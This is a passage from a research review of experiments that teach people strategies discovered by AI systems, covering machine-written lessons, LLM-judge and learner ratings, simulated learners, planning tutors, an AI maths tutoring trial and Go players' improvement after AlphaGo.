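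The course had three parts. Participants first looked for the gates and batteries that powered one bulb and no other. They then sorted gates into those that a test cleared and those that remained suspect. Finally, they chose the better of two ways to find the same fault. Everyone received visual feedback on their answers. One group received only this feedback, a second also received the machine-written lessons, and a third also received short lessons written by an expert.

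Each participant then answered 15 new questions, five in each of three domains: circuits, water pipes with one clog, and searching for a number in an ordered list. The pipe problem has the same structure as the circuit problem, and in the list the same strategy means starting in the middle. The pipe and list questions tested transfer, because nobody had taught the strategy in those settings.

The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took very long to answer the questions. That left 40 in the self-learning control, 62 with machine-written lessons and 42 with expert-written lessons. The preregistered main analysis was a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups differ by comparing the ranks of their scores.

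| Domain | Test statistic, H | p |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical circuits | 2.28 | .32 |
| Water flow | 0.33 | .85 |
| List search | 1.77 | .41 |

None of these results is close to statistically significant. For circuits, differences at least as large as those observed would occur about 32% of the time if the lessons had no effect. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the machine-written lessons taught people more than they learned alone, or that the expert-written lessons did so for participants in general.

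The trial also doesn't prove that the lessons were useless. By the usual formula, a comparison of 40 people with 62 has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It provides little evidence about transfer, because there was no clear gain on circuits that could have carried over to pipes and lists.

### Who may have benefited

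After finding no overall effect, Ai and colleagues divided participants by their first-trial score into 56 strong starters and 88 weak ones. Among the strong starters, people with expert-written lessons did better on circuits than both self-learners (by 1.08 standard deviations, p = .046) and people with machine-written lessons (by 0.97 standard deviations, p = .038). The machine-written lessons were again no better than self-learning (p = .75).

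This could well be real, since a short rule may help people who are already close to the idea. But 56 people across three groups is fewer than 20 per group, and a single question is a poor measure of ability. If the "first trial" was the first test question, it also came after the lessons, so the lessons may have influenced who counted as a strong starter.

The results for the other domains look less reliable. On list search, the expert-written lessons helped strong starters who read slowly. On water flow, they helped strong starters who read quickly, and only on the harder questions (p = .052 against the control). If you divide 144 people in enough ways, some subgroup is likely to show a difference by chance. The researchers call these analyses exploratory. The next step would be a new trial that registers the prediction about strong starters beforehand.

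### Why the machine-written lessons may have failed

Ai and colleagues' preferred explanation is complexity. In the expert's 38-word lesson on choosing a test, the reader learns to note the sizes of the two groups for each test and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The machine-written lesson on the same point is more than 300 words long. It introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", then explains how to apply them in five steps. Nothing in it is hard, but the reader has to find the rule among the other details and remember it.

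The machine-written lesson on sorting gates may have a more serious problem. The expert's version groups gates whose outgoing cables all lead to the test point, while the machine's version groups gates that get their power only from the test point. These rules follow the circuit in opposite directions and can produce different groups when it branches. The researchers chose this lesson because they judged that it explained the strategy correctly, but a participant who followed it literally could still have gone wrong.

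The control group was also hard to beat. Before the circuit questions, everyone appears to have seen a worked example in the instructions. It showed that two of the tests were equally good, because either would leave only two suspects whatever the result. The self-learners therefore had feedback, two solutions to compare and a demonstration of the central idea. This comparison is a fair test of whether a lesson adds something to good practice materials, but it doesn't test whether the lesson would help someone who had only raw examples, as the finance ministry's officials might.

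The lessons came from models released in early 2025, and newer models might write better ones. However, the researchers knew the right strategy and could reject lessons that got it wrong, which would not be possible in an ungrounded domain. For the sorting task, they rejected other high-scoring lessons because these ignored the structure of the circuit. This was not a withheld-answer test, and even with this screening, the process produced no measurable benefit.

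### High ratings without measured learning

The models that scored the lessons had rated those from the full process above lessons from a single model prompted directly with the logic programs, at least when those programs lacked meaningful names or when the model had some context about the task. They also scored explanations produced in the same way for the Island Game and merge sort above the hand-written templates from the earlier trials (p < .001 in both cases). People had learned from those templates, but the model judges marked them down for lacking context and being hard to follow.

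In a domain where answers can't be checked, such as the finance ministry's, ratings may be the only available measure of how well a lesson works. If ratings don't track learning, the ministry could spend years making its lessons more pleasant to read without making them teach any better.

One reason for the mismatch is that the scoring criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy, helpfulness and clarity. A long lesson with named tools and numbered steps does well on several of these, even if a tired reader would struggle with it. The judges could also miss errors. One lesson assumed that a test point always divides the circuit into the gates before it and the gates after it, which is wrong for many circuits. The three judges gave it 8, 6 and 9.

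Ai and colleagues conclude that such ratings do not predict human learning, but their evidence shows only that a high rating does not guarantee learning. The judges used the expert-written circuit lessons as reference answers rather than rating them, so the trial never compared ratings and learning for the same pair of texts. The comparison with hand-written templates involved other tasks, and nobody tested the machine-written versions for those tasks with people. To find out how well ratings predict learning, researchers would need to rate a few dozen lessons, teach a group of people with each one, and compare the ratings with how much each group learned.

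### Learners' own ratings

People who have just used an explanation might judge it better than a language model would. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) tested explanations meant to carry over from one domain to another, and collected both ratings and performance data. XAI, or explainable AI, is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable.

Their explanations are lists of weights. In a model of diabetes risk, each factor, such as age or body mass index, has a number that indicates how strongly it raises or lowers the prediction. A person who has learned these weights and moves on to a model of heart disease could memorise a second list. Wang and colleagues teach the changes instead:

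new weight = scale × old weight

In their example, body mass index has roughly the same weight for heart disease, age counts 1.6 times as much, and average blood sugar counts about a fifth as much, in the opposite direction. When fitting the model, they penalise every scale that differs from 1, so that most weights stay the same and the learner has few changes to remember. A more complicated version handles two models that use different inputs, such as body mass index in one and height and weight in the other.

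In the first experiment, 400 people switched between predicting two things, either diabetes and heart disease or two sizes of air-pollution particle. In the second, 222 people switched between two sets of inputs. Some participants received no explanation of the new model. They had learned the old weights and saw the correct output after each estimate, so they were close to a self-learning control. Others received either an ordinary explanation of the new model or one that showed what had changed from the old model. Explaining the changes generally gave the best results, though less consistently in the second experiment, especially for health.

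Participants' ratings hardly reflected this. The researchers asked them how helpful, easy to use and clear the explanations were, with seven ratings for each of the two applications in each of the two experiments, or 28 in all. The type of explanation significantly affected only two of these ratings, both for the air-pollution application in the first experiment. But it significantly affected how well people recalled the new model's weights in both applications of both experiments. Some of that difference was to be expected, because people in the no-explanation group had never seen the new weights. Even so, they mostly rated their experience about as highly as everyone else did.

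In smaller sessions, Wang and colleagues asked students to think aloud, and several preferred the ordinary explanation because it was simpler. Others had no explanation for the new model and reused the old model's weights, in one case even for inputs that the two models did not share. Concept teaching carries a similar danger, because a person may apply a good concept where it no longer holds, and she cannot rely on a feeling of understanding to detect the mistake.

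The experiments measured how well people could predict the output of the AI's explanation, not how well they could predict disease or pollution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the model has learned a false pattern, the learner will learn it too. They also limit their method to closely related domains that share many inputs. They say it could not transfer knowledge from house prices to medical diagnosis, and chess and banking regulation are surely less related than those two.

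### When a rating is the only result

Some teaching experiments measure only ratings. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled people use but struggle to put into words. They gave GPT-4o a set of 320 short conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake in mathematics, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model used these to write an eight-step guide to how experts respond.

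The researchers then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics. After exclusions, between 85 and 99 people in each of five groups wrote replies to five new mistakes. One group read the eight-step guide. Another read a three-step framework that earlier researchers had built from interviews with four expert tutors. A control group read no guidance, only the three example conversations that every group saw. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The researchers then calculated how far each novice fell short of an expert who had answered the same pupil.

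| Guidance | Average shortfall against experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None, examples only | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written from conversations | −0.09 |

The design includes a proper control, so E_ex can be estimated, and it is 0.93 points for GPT-4o's guide. The guide also beat the experts' framework by 0.52 points (p < .01). The gain is substantial for a few minutes of reading, if the score measures something worthwhile.

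Most of the guide's advantage over the framework was in caring, where the difference was 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was not significant (p = .65). The guide's second step tells tutors to start by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the people who read the guide opened with a phrase like "Good try". This is decent advice, but it isn't something only expert teachers know. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, those based on general tips from a college tutoring website scored higher for caring than those based on the guide. The guide's replies scored higher for usefulness, where knowledge of mathematics teaching should matter. The researchers did not give the general tips to novices, so the novices' improvement may have had little to do with anything specific to expert mathematics tutors.

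The experts' framework was also a weak baseline. The tutor has to identify the type of error, then choose a strategy and the intention behind it from around ten options each. It reads more like a scheme for classifying tutors' decisions than a lesson for beginners. The longer text worked better here, but the shorter one seemed to work better for some people in the circuit trial, so length may matter less than whether readers can tell what to do next.

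Cho and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings in two ways. A second model, Grok 4 Fast, produced similar results. Eight people with tutoring experience also scored a sample of 40 replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness, which is the quality closer to learning. The experiment shows that a model can write guidance that makes novices' replies look better to informed readers. No pupil read the replies, so it doesn't show whether children would learn more from them.

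The researchers could have measured learning by showing pupils the replies and then giving them a similar problem, since answers in primary-school arithmetic are easy to check. They used ratings because those are easier to collect, which is understandable, but it meant they couldn't test whether the ratings predicted learning.

### Simulated learners

Running the same test on language models instead of people is cheaper. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave explanations to language models, asked the models to act as study participants, and compared the results with those of published human experiments.

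Researchers can ask a model to rate a lesson, or they can have it simulate a learner by reading the lesson and answering new questions, which they then mark. An impressive but useless explanation can get a high rating, but it won't help the simulated learner answer correctly. The AlphaZero researchers used the same idea when they tested whether a weaker network could learn from their chess positions.

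Kenny and colleagues based their teaching test on an experiment by Greta Warren, Ruth Byrne and Mark Keane in which people learned to predict blood alcohol levels. People who saw counterfactual explanations, which show what change would have reversed the result, got 63.6% right on new cases. Those who saw causal explanations, which name a factor behind the result, got 61.4%, and those who saw no explanation got 59.0%. The blood alcohol formula was probably in the language models' training data, so Kenny's team invented a replacement task with five unnamed variables and a rule that could not have been there. The team gave each model five labelled examples, with or without explanations, and asked it 300 questions in each condition.

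Eight of the 14 models put the three conditions in exactly the human order, and 13 correlated positively with it. Three conditions have six possible orders, so a model guessing at random would match the human order one time in six and correlate positively half the time. Two or three of 14 independent guessers would match exactly. The models did clearly better, but they are far from independent because they all saw the same five examples and the same questions.

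Counterfactuals might also have come first simply because each one is a second labelled example, which gave models in that condition ten cases to learn from instead of five. People may benefit from counterfactuals for the same reason or a different one, and the agreement between models and people on the order doesn't show which.

Kenny and colleagues give a useful condition for when simulation will get the order right. A model's average score need not equal the human average. Suppose explanation *i* really is better for people than explanation *j*, and let μ be the human average and ε the amount by which the model's average differs from it. The model will rank the two correctly if

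|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|

that is, if its errors on the two explanations differ by less than the true gap. They compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if both read too high by a similar amount.

The circuit lessons illustrate how this could fail. Suppose people average 0.70 with a short lesson and 0.62 with a long one. A model scores 0.85 with the short lesson, which is 0.15 too high. Reading a long text takes it little effort, so it scores 0.89 with the long lesson, which is 0.27 too high. These errors differ by 0.12, more than the 0.08 gap between the human scores, so the model ranks the long lesson first. A simulated learner may be least reliable in reflecting the effort of reading and remembering, which seems to have hurt the human learners.

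The models also did worse on another human study, in which healthcare professionals used three kinds of explanation to improve a prediction model. The professionals' results differed little between the three kinds. Twelve of the 14 language models had a positive correlation with the human order, but only five had an interval entirely above zero. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, which had matched the human order exactly on the teaching task, had negative correlations here. Kenny and colleagues recommend simulation for comparing clearly different kinds of explanation and do not expect it to replace tests with people.

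An informative next experiment would be to give both sets of circuit lessons to simulated learners. If the simulated learners learned no more from the machine-written lessons than from examples alone, simulation would have revealed a failure that the model judges missed, and researchers could use it to screen lessons before paying for a human trial. This would not help the finance ministry much, because marking simulated learners' answers still requires an answer key. The ministry could use the method only on past or invented cases whose answers somebody knows.

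## Experiments teaching planning strategies discovered by AI

The circuit trial gave people a strategy in words, and they learned no more from it than from practice alone. Falk Lieder and his colleagues, many of them at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, have tried teaching through corrections instead. A program computes a good strategy for planning in some task, then corrects people whenever their planning departs from it during practice. They have to work out the general rule from the corrections.

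The strategies concern planning itself: which consequences to look at first, and when to stop looking and act.

### Computing a strategy for someone with limited time

A person who tried to examine every consequence of every option would never decide anything. Lieder's group therefore counts thinking as a cost and looks for the strategy with the highest value of

expected reward of the decision − expected cost of reaching it

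They call such a strategy resource-rational. Callaway, Jain and colleagues measured both parts with a computer game in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022). The player moves a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three moves, and each location on the way adds or subtracts money. The game hides these amounts, but before moving, the player can click on any location to reveal its amount for $1 in game money. The clicks stand in for thoughts, so the researchers can see both how people plan and what they decide.

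The amounts get larger towards the edge. A first location is worth −4, −2, 2 or 4, a second −8, −4, 4 or 8, and a third −48, −24, 24 or 48, with the four values at each location equally likely.

A smaller web with only two paths, A and B, shows what the strategy does. Before any click, both paths are worth zero on average. Suppose the player looks at the last location on path A. Half the time it is positive, with an average of 36, and she takes path A. Otherwise she takes path B, which is still worth zero on average. The look therefore gains her 18, or 17 after the fee. The same calculation for the other locations gives much less:

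| Location she looks at | Average gain | After the $1 fee |
|---|---|---|
| First on the path | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 2 |
| Last | 18 | 17 |

A look is worth paying for only if it can change the decision, and the last location can change it most.

The player also has to know when to stop looking. If path A ends in 48, path B cannot end higher, so she should take path A. If path A ends in 24, there is a one-in-four chance that path B ends in 48, which would gain her another 24. A second look is then worth 6, or 5 after the fee. It is worth the same if path A ends in −24, because it may save her from a −48 on path B. One of these two cases comes up half the time, so the first look is worth 17 + 2.5 = 19.5, not counting any gain from breaking ties.

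This method of starting from the last possible click and working back is called backward induction. Callaway and colleagues used it to compute Q(b, c), the value of making click c when the player knows b and then continuing as well as possible. The cost of a mistake is the difference between the best click and the one the player made:

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c), with the maximum taken over all possible clicks c′

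In the two-path web, moving without looking at anything loses 19.5. Looking at the first location first loses at most 1, because the player can still look at the end afterwards.

In the full game, the best strategy is to look at the ends of paths until a 48 appears, then go there at once. If no end has a 48, the player takes the path with the best end and checks earlier locations only to break a tie.

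### Correcting each step

The tutoring program checks every click and imposes no wait after a good one. After a poor click, it highlights the locations the player should have clicked and makes her wait two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss. A player who moves without any planning waits 42 seconds.

Callaway and colleagues compared this with two other kinds of practice. One group played without feedback, much like a self-learning control. Another received feedback only on the first move, such as being told they should have gone left. This feedback was accurate but not very useful, because the best direction changes from one web to the next.

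Each person practised for ten rounds and then, in most of the experiments, played 20 test rounds without feedback. Scores are scaled so that picking paths at random gives 0 and the best strategy gives 100. Where the researchers couldn't compute the best strategy, 100 is the result of a close approximation. The participants in each experiment in the table were split fairly evenly between the groups.

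| Experiment | People | Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | New webs | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| 2 | 297 | Five-step flight planning | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| 3 | 297, of whom 248 returned | Flight planning 24 hours later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| 4 | 179 | Webs with equal ranges at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| 5 | 963 | Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

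In the first experiment, feedback on planning clearly improved people's scores on the trained task. People who had received feedback looked at an end first in 97.7% of test rounds, compared with 66.1% for those who hadn't, and this difference accounted for the whole improvement. But since the rate was 66.1% even without feedback, most people found the idea with a little practice. The tutor helped people use a fairly natural strategy more reliably, which is easier than teaching a concept they lack.

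Flight planning was harder because it had five steps instead of three, each look cost $3, and the amounts could take any value. The benefit carried over to this task and was still there a day later.

In the fourth experiment, people trained and were tested on webs where early and late locations were equally important, so looking at the end first worked less well than before. The best strategy for these webs has a complicated rule for when to stop. Scores were 18 points higher than with practice alone, but people used a strategy resembling the best one in only 16.8% of cases, up from 0.6%. Most of them evidently improved without learning the strategy the program had computed.

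The road trip was the most realistic test. Participants typed city names into a search engine to find hotel prices, paid for their time online, and had to finish in a city with an airport. Hotels in airport cities cost from $100 to $380, while other hotels cost between $130 and $145, so it again made sense to plan backwards from the end. People trained on planning scored about 8 points more than those who had practised without feedback and about 10 more than a fourth group that had watched a video on planning. They scored only 3 points more than the group given feedback on moves, and that difference was not significant (p = .20).

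All four groups had also just answered questions about what they had learned and how it might apply to a road trip. Callaway and colleagues reasonably regard the result as an upper limit on what to expect in real life, where nobody gives that hint.

A sixth experiment, with 417 people, tested the waits and the highlighted corrections separately. People scored 75.8 with no feedback, 77.7 with waits alone, 71.8 with corrections alone, and 87.5 with both. Neither component helped significantly on its own, so telling people the right step was not enough to teach the strategy here. Callaway and colleagues conclude that the waits are especially important, but the data seem too imprecise to support that, because the uncertainty ranges for waits alone and corrections alone overlap heavily.

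"Correct" has an exact meaning in these experiments because the researchers wrote the rules of the game. The assumption that clicks and fees represent thinking is weaker. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that people may also plan without clicking, and that a $1 fee is only a rough measure of mental effort.

### Planning with unreliable information

Looking at a location in the spider game reveals its true value, whereas thinking about a real decision usually gives only an estimate, which further thought may change. Heindrich, Consul and Lieder built a tutor for this situation, first released in 2023 and described in *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2024). Participants planned a flight through a network of 60 airports, and each look at an airport gave a noisy reading of its value.

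A planner should combine each reading with what she already believes, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose the values of distant airports vary around zero with a standard deviation of 20, and readings vary around the truth with a standard deviation of about 14. A first reading of 30 should raise her estimate from 0 to 20, and a second reading of 30 should raise it to 24. Looking again is worthwhile when two routes seem about equally good, because a small change in an estimate could reverse the choice.

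Exact backward induction is impossible because a player can repeat a look any number of times. The researchers' algorithm, MGPO, considers only the next look. It scores that look as the chance that the reading will change the plan, times the average improvement if it does, minus the cost of the look. A look counted as "correct" if MGPO rated it best or nearly best, so the answer key was an approximation.

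The researchers recruited 330 people and excluded 37. One group trained with the tutor, starting with 8 airports and working up to 60. A second group practised alone. A third had a dummy tutor that gave random options, demonstrations and corrections, to control for the time and attention that tutoring takes. Everyone then planned ten flights without help.

| | Tutor | Dummy tutor | Practice alone |
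|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 22.67 | 14.11 | 11.46 |
| Planned from the destination back | 71.4% | 43.1% | 16.1% |
| Median share of looks matching MGPO's | 32% | 25% | 12% |

People trained by the tutor scored about as well as MGPO, whose median on the same flights was 22.41, although they chose the same look as it did only about a third of the time. They could do this because Heindrich and colleagues scored the expected value of the chosen route minus the cost of the looks, not agreement with the algorithm. The grandmaster study counted only AlphaZero's own move as correct, and by a similar standard these learners would have failed most of the time.

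The tutor was much less successful at teaching the new part of the task, deciding when to look again. The median score for agreement with MGPO on this was zero in every group, and the trained group's mean was only 0.18. People mainly learned to start from the destination, the same lesson as in the spider game.

After the experiment, Heindrich and colleagues improved MGPO. In simulations, the new version scored an average of 5.61 points more than the one people had learned from. They infer that their result is a lower bound on what the tutor can do, but that holds only if the better strategy is as easy to learn. The improvement also shows that a tutor can successfully teach an inferior strategy. The researchers could measure the shortfall because they could test both versions in a simulator.

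### Choosing between projects

*Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects* (Heindrich and Lieder, 2024) applies the same approach to a task closer to the decisions real organisations make. The task is based on a choice an Iranian financial institution faced between five projects, which six advisers had rated from one to five on six criteria, including economic effects, risk and organisational readiness.

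In the training version, participants paid a fee for each rating and could request at most five. The algorithm's strategy was to start with any project and ask one of the two most reliable advisers to rate it on the most important criterion. If the rating was below five, a participant following the strategy would move on to another project. If it was five, they would ask the other reliable adviser for a second opinion and choose the project if that was also five.

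The researchers recruited 301 people and again compared the tutor with a dummy tutor and with practice alone. They set the average score for random requests at zero and measured other scores in standard deviations of the participants' scores. The trained group scored 0.33, the dummy group 0.02 and the group that practised alone −0.02. The algorithm scored 1.17, so the trained group's improvement over random requests was a little over a quarter of the algorithm's. As with the flights, people learned where to look first but hardly ever learned when to check again. Their first request was good 56% of the time, compared with 33% after practice alone. When a first rating was five, they sought the second opinion only 11% of the time, compared with 7% after practice alone.

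A request counted as "correct" if the algorithm rated it practically equal to the best one, and that rating depended heavily on how Heindrich and Lieder had modelled the decision. They took the weights of the criteria from the institution, which put 0.47 of the total on organisational readiness. They assumed a fee of $5,000 and stakes of $10 million, which they describe as rough estimates. Most importantly, they judged an adviser's reliability by how close the adviser's ratings were to the average of the others'. An adviser who alone spotted a fatal flaw would have counted as unreliable, and the tutor would have taught people to consult someone else.

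The projects in the test were also simulated. A good project was one with a high weighted score, and nobody compared such scores with the outcomes of real projects. The experiment shows that people can learn to use a model of a decision more efficiently, but not that they would choose better projects, which would also require the model to be right. Heindrich and Lieder admit that nobody knows how precise the model's estimates need to be. They still suggest using the method for policy decisions, where people often disagree about the weights and the advisers' reliability.

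### Strategies passed from person to person

A strategy that people have learned from a machine may be lost when they teach it to others. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, studied this in an online experiment with 1,155 people. Each participant made ten moves through a network of linked nodes and collected the reward on each link they followed. Some links gave 200 points repeatedly. To reach the links that gave 400, a player first had to take three losses of 50, which people tend to avoid. Players could earn up to 2,650 points if they accepted the losses, but at most 2,000 if they took only immediate gains.

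A learning program found the better strategy in about five minutes of practice on 1,000 networks. It first learned to take immediate gains and only later learned to accept early losses.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were trained machines. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. On each of four networks, they watched that player's moves, copied them, and then tried the same network unaided. They then solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from these solutions but received no explanation in words.

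In the 15 populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and it spread to four others. In all 15 populations with machines, people learned the strategy at first, and 9 of these populations (60%) kept it until the last generation. With so few populations, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 32% to 84%. Keeping the strategy required only that every generation have some successful players, not a majority. When asked to describe their approach, about 30 to 50% of the players in these populations mentioned accepting losses on purpose.

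Populations with machines outscored those without by an average of 405 points in the first generation of learners and 229 points (interval 72 to 407) in the last. Part of the strategy's benefit may have been lost over the generations, although the one discovery in a human population also narrowed the gap.

This is better evidence of concept teaching than the spider game, because people almost never found the strategy themselves. They also had to apply it to networks they had never seen. The new networks followed the same hidden rules, though. Before the experiment, the researchers had also removed the roughly 9% of networks in which taking immediate gains beat accepting losses, so learners never saw a case where the lesson was wrong.

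Brinkmann and colleagues name three conditions for a machine's strategy to persist among people. It must be hard for people to discover, easy enough to learn and pass on, and visibly better than the alternatives. In their pilot studies, some strategies failed the first condition because people found them without help, and others failed the second because they required long, exact sequences of moves that people could not learn. In computer simulations, strategies died out when rewards were noisy or when learners paid too little attention to them.

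The third condition contributed much to the experiment's result. About 87% of participants chose to learn from the highest-scoring player they were offered, so a population could recover the strategy as long as a few people still had it. Officials at the finance ministry have no such scores, so they would have to choose whom to learn from by reputation or persuasiveness, and a false idea could spread that way as easily as a true one.

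### Feedback from an optimal policy

In some puzzles, the best move can be identified without modelling. *Fostering human learning in sequential decision-making* (Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava, 2024) used the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A program computed the shortest solution from every position, and a move counted as good if it brought the player closer to the target and bad otherwise.

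The researchers assigned 20 people to each of five kinds of training. Everyone attempted a four-disk puzzle ten times, then a five-disk puzzle five times without feedback. An attempt failed if it took more than one and a half times the minimum number of moves. The sub-goal was a position partway to the target.

| Training | Solved with four disks | Solved with five disks |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 58% | 28% |
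| "Good move" or "bad move" after every move | 91.5% | 41% |
| The same feedback, only on request and for a small penalty | 62% | 35% |
| Sub-goal only | 52.5% | 22% |
| Sub-goal and feedback on every move | 94% | 54% |

The middle column overstates what people learned, because they still had the feedback while solving those puzzles. The five-disk results are a better measure of learning. They suggest that feedback taught people something, especially with a sub-goal, but each figure comes from only 20 people. Gupta and colleagues report p = .039 for feedback alone compared with no feedback, but they appear to have counted each person's five attempts as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

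People who knew the sub-goal, a key position, but got no feedback on their moves did no better than people who knew nothing about it. Gupta and colleagues suspect that having two targets confused people.

### An AI tutor in British classrooms

Of the studies in this group, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) moves furthest from laboratory games towards schools. It reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Eedi is an online mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a language model that Google adapted for teaching.

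When a student got a question wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive short pre-written hints and 74 to chat with a tutor. In the chat group, they also randomized whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them. A human tutor checked every draft before the student saw it, and approved 76.4% unchanged or with only one or two characters changed.

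The most informative measure was whether students correctly answered the first question on the next topic before receiving any help. After tutoring by LearnLM, 66.2% did so, compared with 60.7% after tutoring by a human and 56.2% after a hint. The difference between LearnLM and human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval of −1.4 to 12.4. The LearnLM Team puts the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6% and calls this "a clear advantage". But the interval includes zero, which supports a weaker claim, that supervised AI tutoring was probably no worse than human tutoring and may have been somewhat better.

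The trial is good evidence about an AI system's ability to explain known material under supervision, but it provides little evidence about teaching concepts that people lack. The students were learning ordinary school mathematics, and the supervisors knew the right answers. The platform also gave LearnLM the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.

### How far apart the trained and tested tasks were

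Most of these studies tested people on something very close to what they had practised.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Callaway and colleagues, experiments 1, 4 and 6 | Webs | New webs with the same rules |
| Experiments 2 and 3 | Three-step webs | Five-step flights with costlier looks |
| Experiment 5 | Three-step webs | A road trip with a search engine and time pressure |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Flights through 8 to 60 airports | New flights through 60 airports |
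| Heindrich and Lieder | Simulated projects | New simulated projects, same advisers and weights |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Networks with hidden rules | New networks with the same rules |
| Gupta and colleagues | Four disks | Five disks |
| LearnLM Team and Eedi | One mathematics topic | The next topic, which builds on it |

The planning tutor had a small benefit on the road trip, the task least like the training task. Compared with practice without feedback, its effect was 0.59 standard deviations on new webs, 0.44 on flights the same day, 0.69 on flights a day later and 0.18 on the road trip.

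Even in the road trip task, prices varied most at the final stops, which was the feature that made the strategy work. Callaway and colleagues had likewise chosen the amounts in the flight task so that planning from the end would remain close to the best strategy. In a seventh experiment, they tested people in a setting where the strategy was neither especially good nor especially bad, and people kept using it. They conclude that learners find it hard to tell where the strategy is useful, and they want researchers to solve this problem before anyone uses such tutors in the real world.

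They also suggest avoiding the problem of distant transfer by training people on the real task or a very similar one. This may well be possible for recruiters reading applications or employees trying to stay focused. But it requires a model of the task good enough to compute the right feedback, and nobody can check such a model before using it for a reform that a country will attempt only once.

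## What happened to Go and chess players after superhuman programs

Professional Go and chess players can now practice the game itself with a program that grades any move they try. Nobody randomly assigned them to this training, but researchers have used decades of archived tournament games to study whether people play better once superhuman programs exist.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, although Go players learn from childhood to play such moves on the third or fourth. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. In an interview quoted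 in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, says the idea is now part of Go knowledge. His recollection is worth checking against the games people have played since.

### Better moves after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position, a superhuman program called KataGo chose its own move and estimated the player's chance of winning after either choice:

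quality = 100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the player scores 97.

Move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose after 2016, by an average of about 0.6 percentage points per move. Over the 30 moves a player makes in this part of the game, that would raise the chance of winning by roughly 18 percentage points if the opponent had not improved too.

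Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. After 2016, players left known sequences sooner, and their new moves got better. The table shows average quality compared with an ordinary move before 2016:

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

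New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves and are now almost as good. But this explains very little of the overall improvement. Only about one move in 60 counts as new, so the extra gain on new moves adds less than 0.01 points to the average. New moves may lead to positions that players handle better later, but the regression doesn't measure that. The article's title makes a stronger claim about the role of novelty than its text does.

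### Copying moves or judging better

A player who repeats a program's move in a position she has memorised is imitating it. If she can use the idea behind the move in positions she has not studied, she has learned a concept in the strict sense. Both raise her score, so Shin and colleagues ran several checks for memorisation:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the remaining moves still rose.
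- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left every earlier sequence, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice. These improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves by a superhuman program to the archive, as if it had played them before 2016. People's sequences still became new earlier in the game than before.

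They conclude that memorisation cannot be the only explanation. The checks are convincing evidence that players don't simply recite whole openings, but less convincing evidence that they don't learn smaller patterns. One different stone makes a whole game new, even if one corner of the board matches hundreds of others. Go players memorise standard corner sequences called *joseki*. Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, rediscovered the human *joseki* and then replaced some with its own, which top players now study. A player can use one of these on a board that is otherwise new to her. Her move may also be one she saw in another program, even if it isn't KataGo's top-ranked move.

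*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero far more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying AI solutions. Agreement alone doesn't show copying, because players who understood the game better would also agree with a stronger program more often.

The archives also don't show which idea a player learned. A rise in average quality could come from one widely used corner pattern or from many subtle ideas. Schut and colleagues, by contrast, knew which concept each of their chess puzzles came from.

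### Watching a program and questioning it

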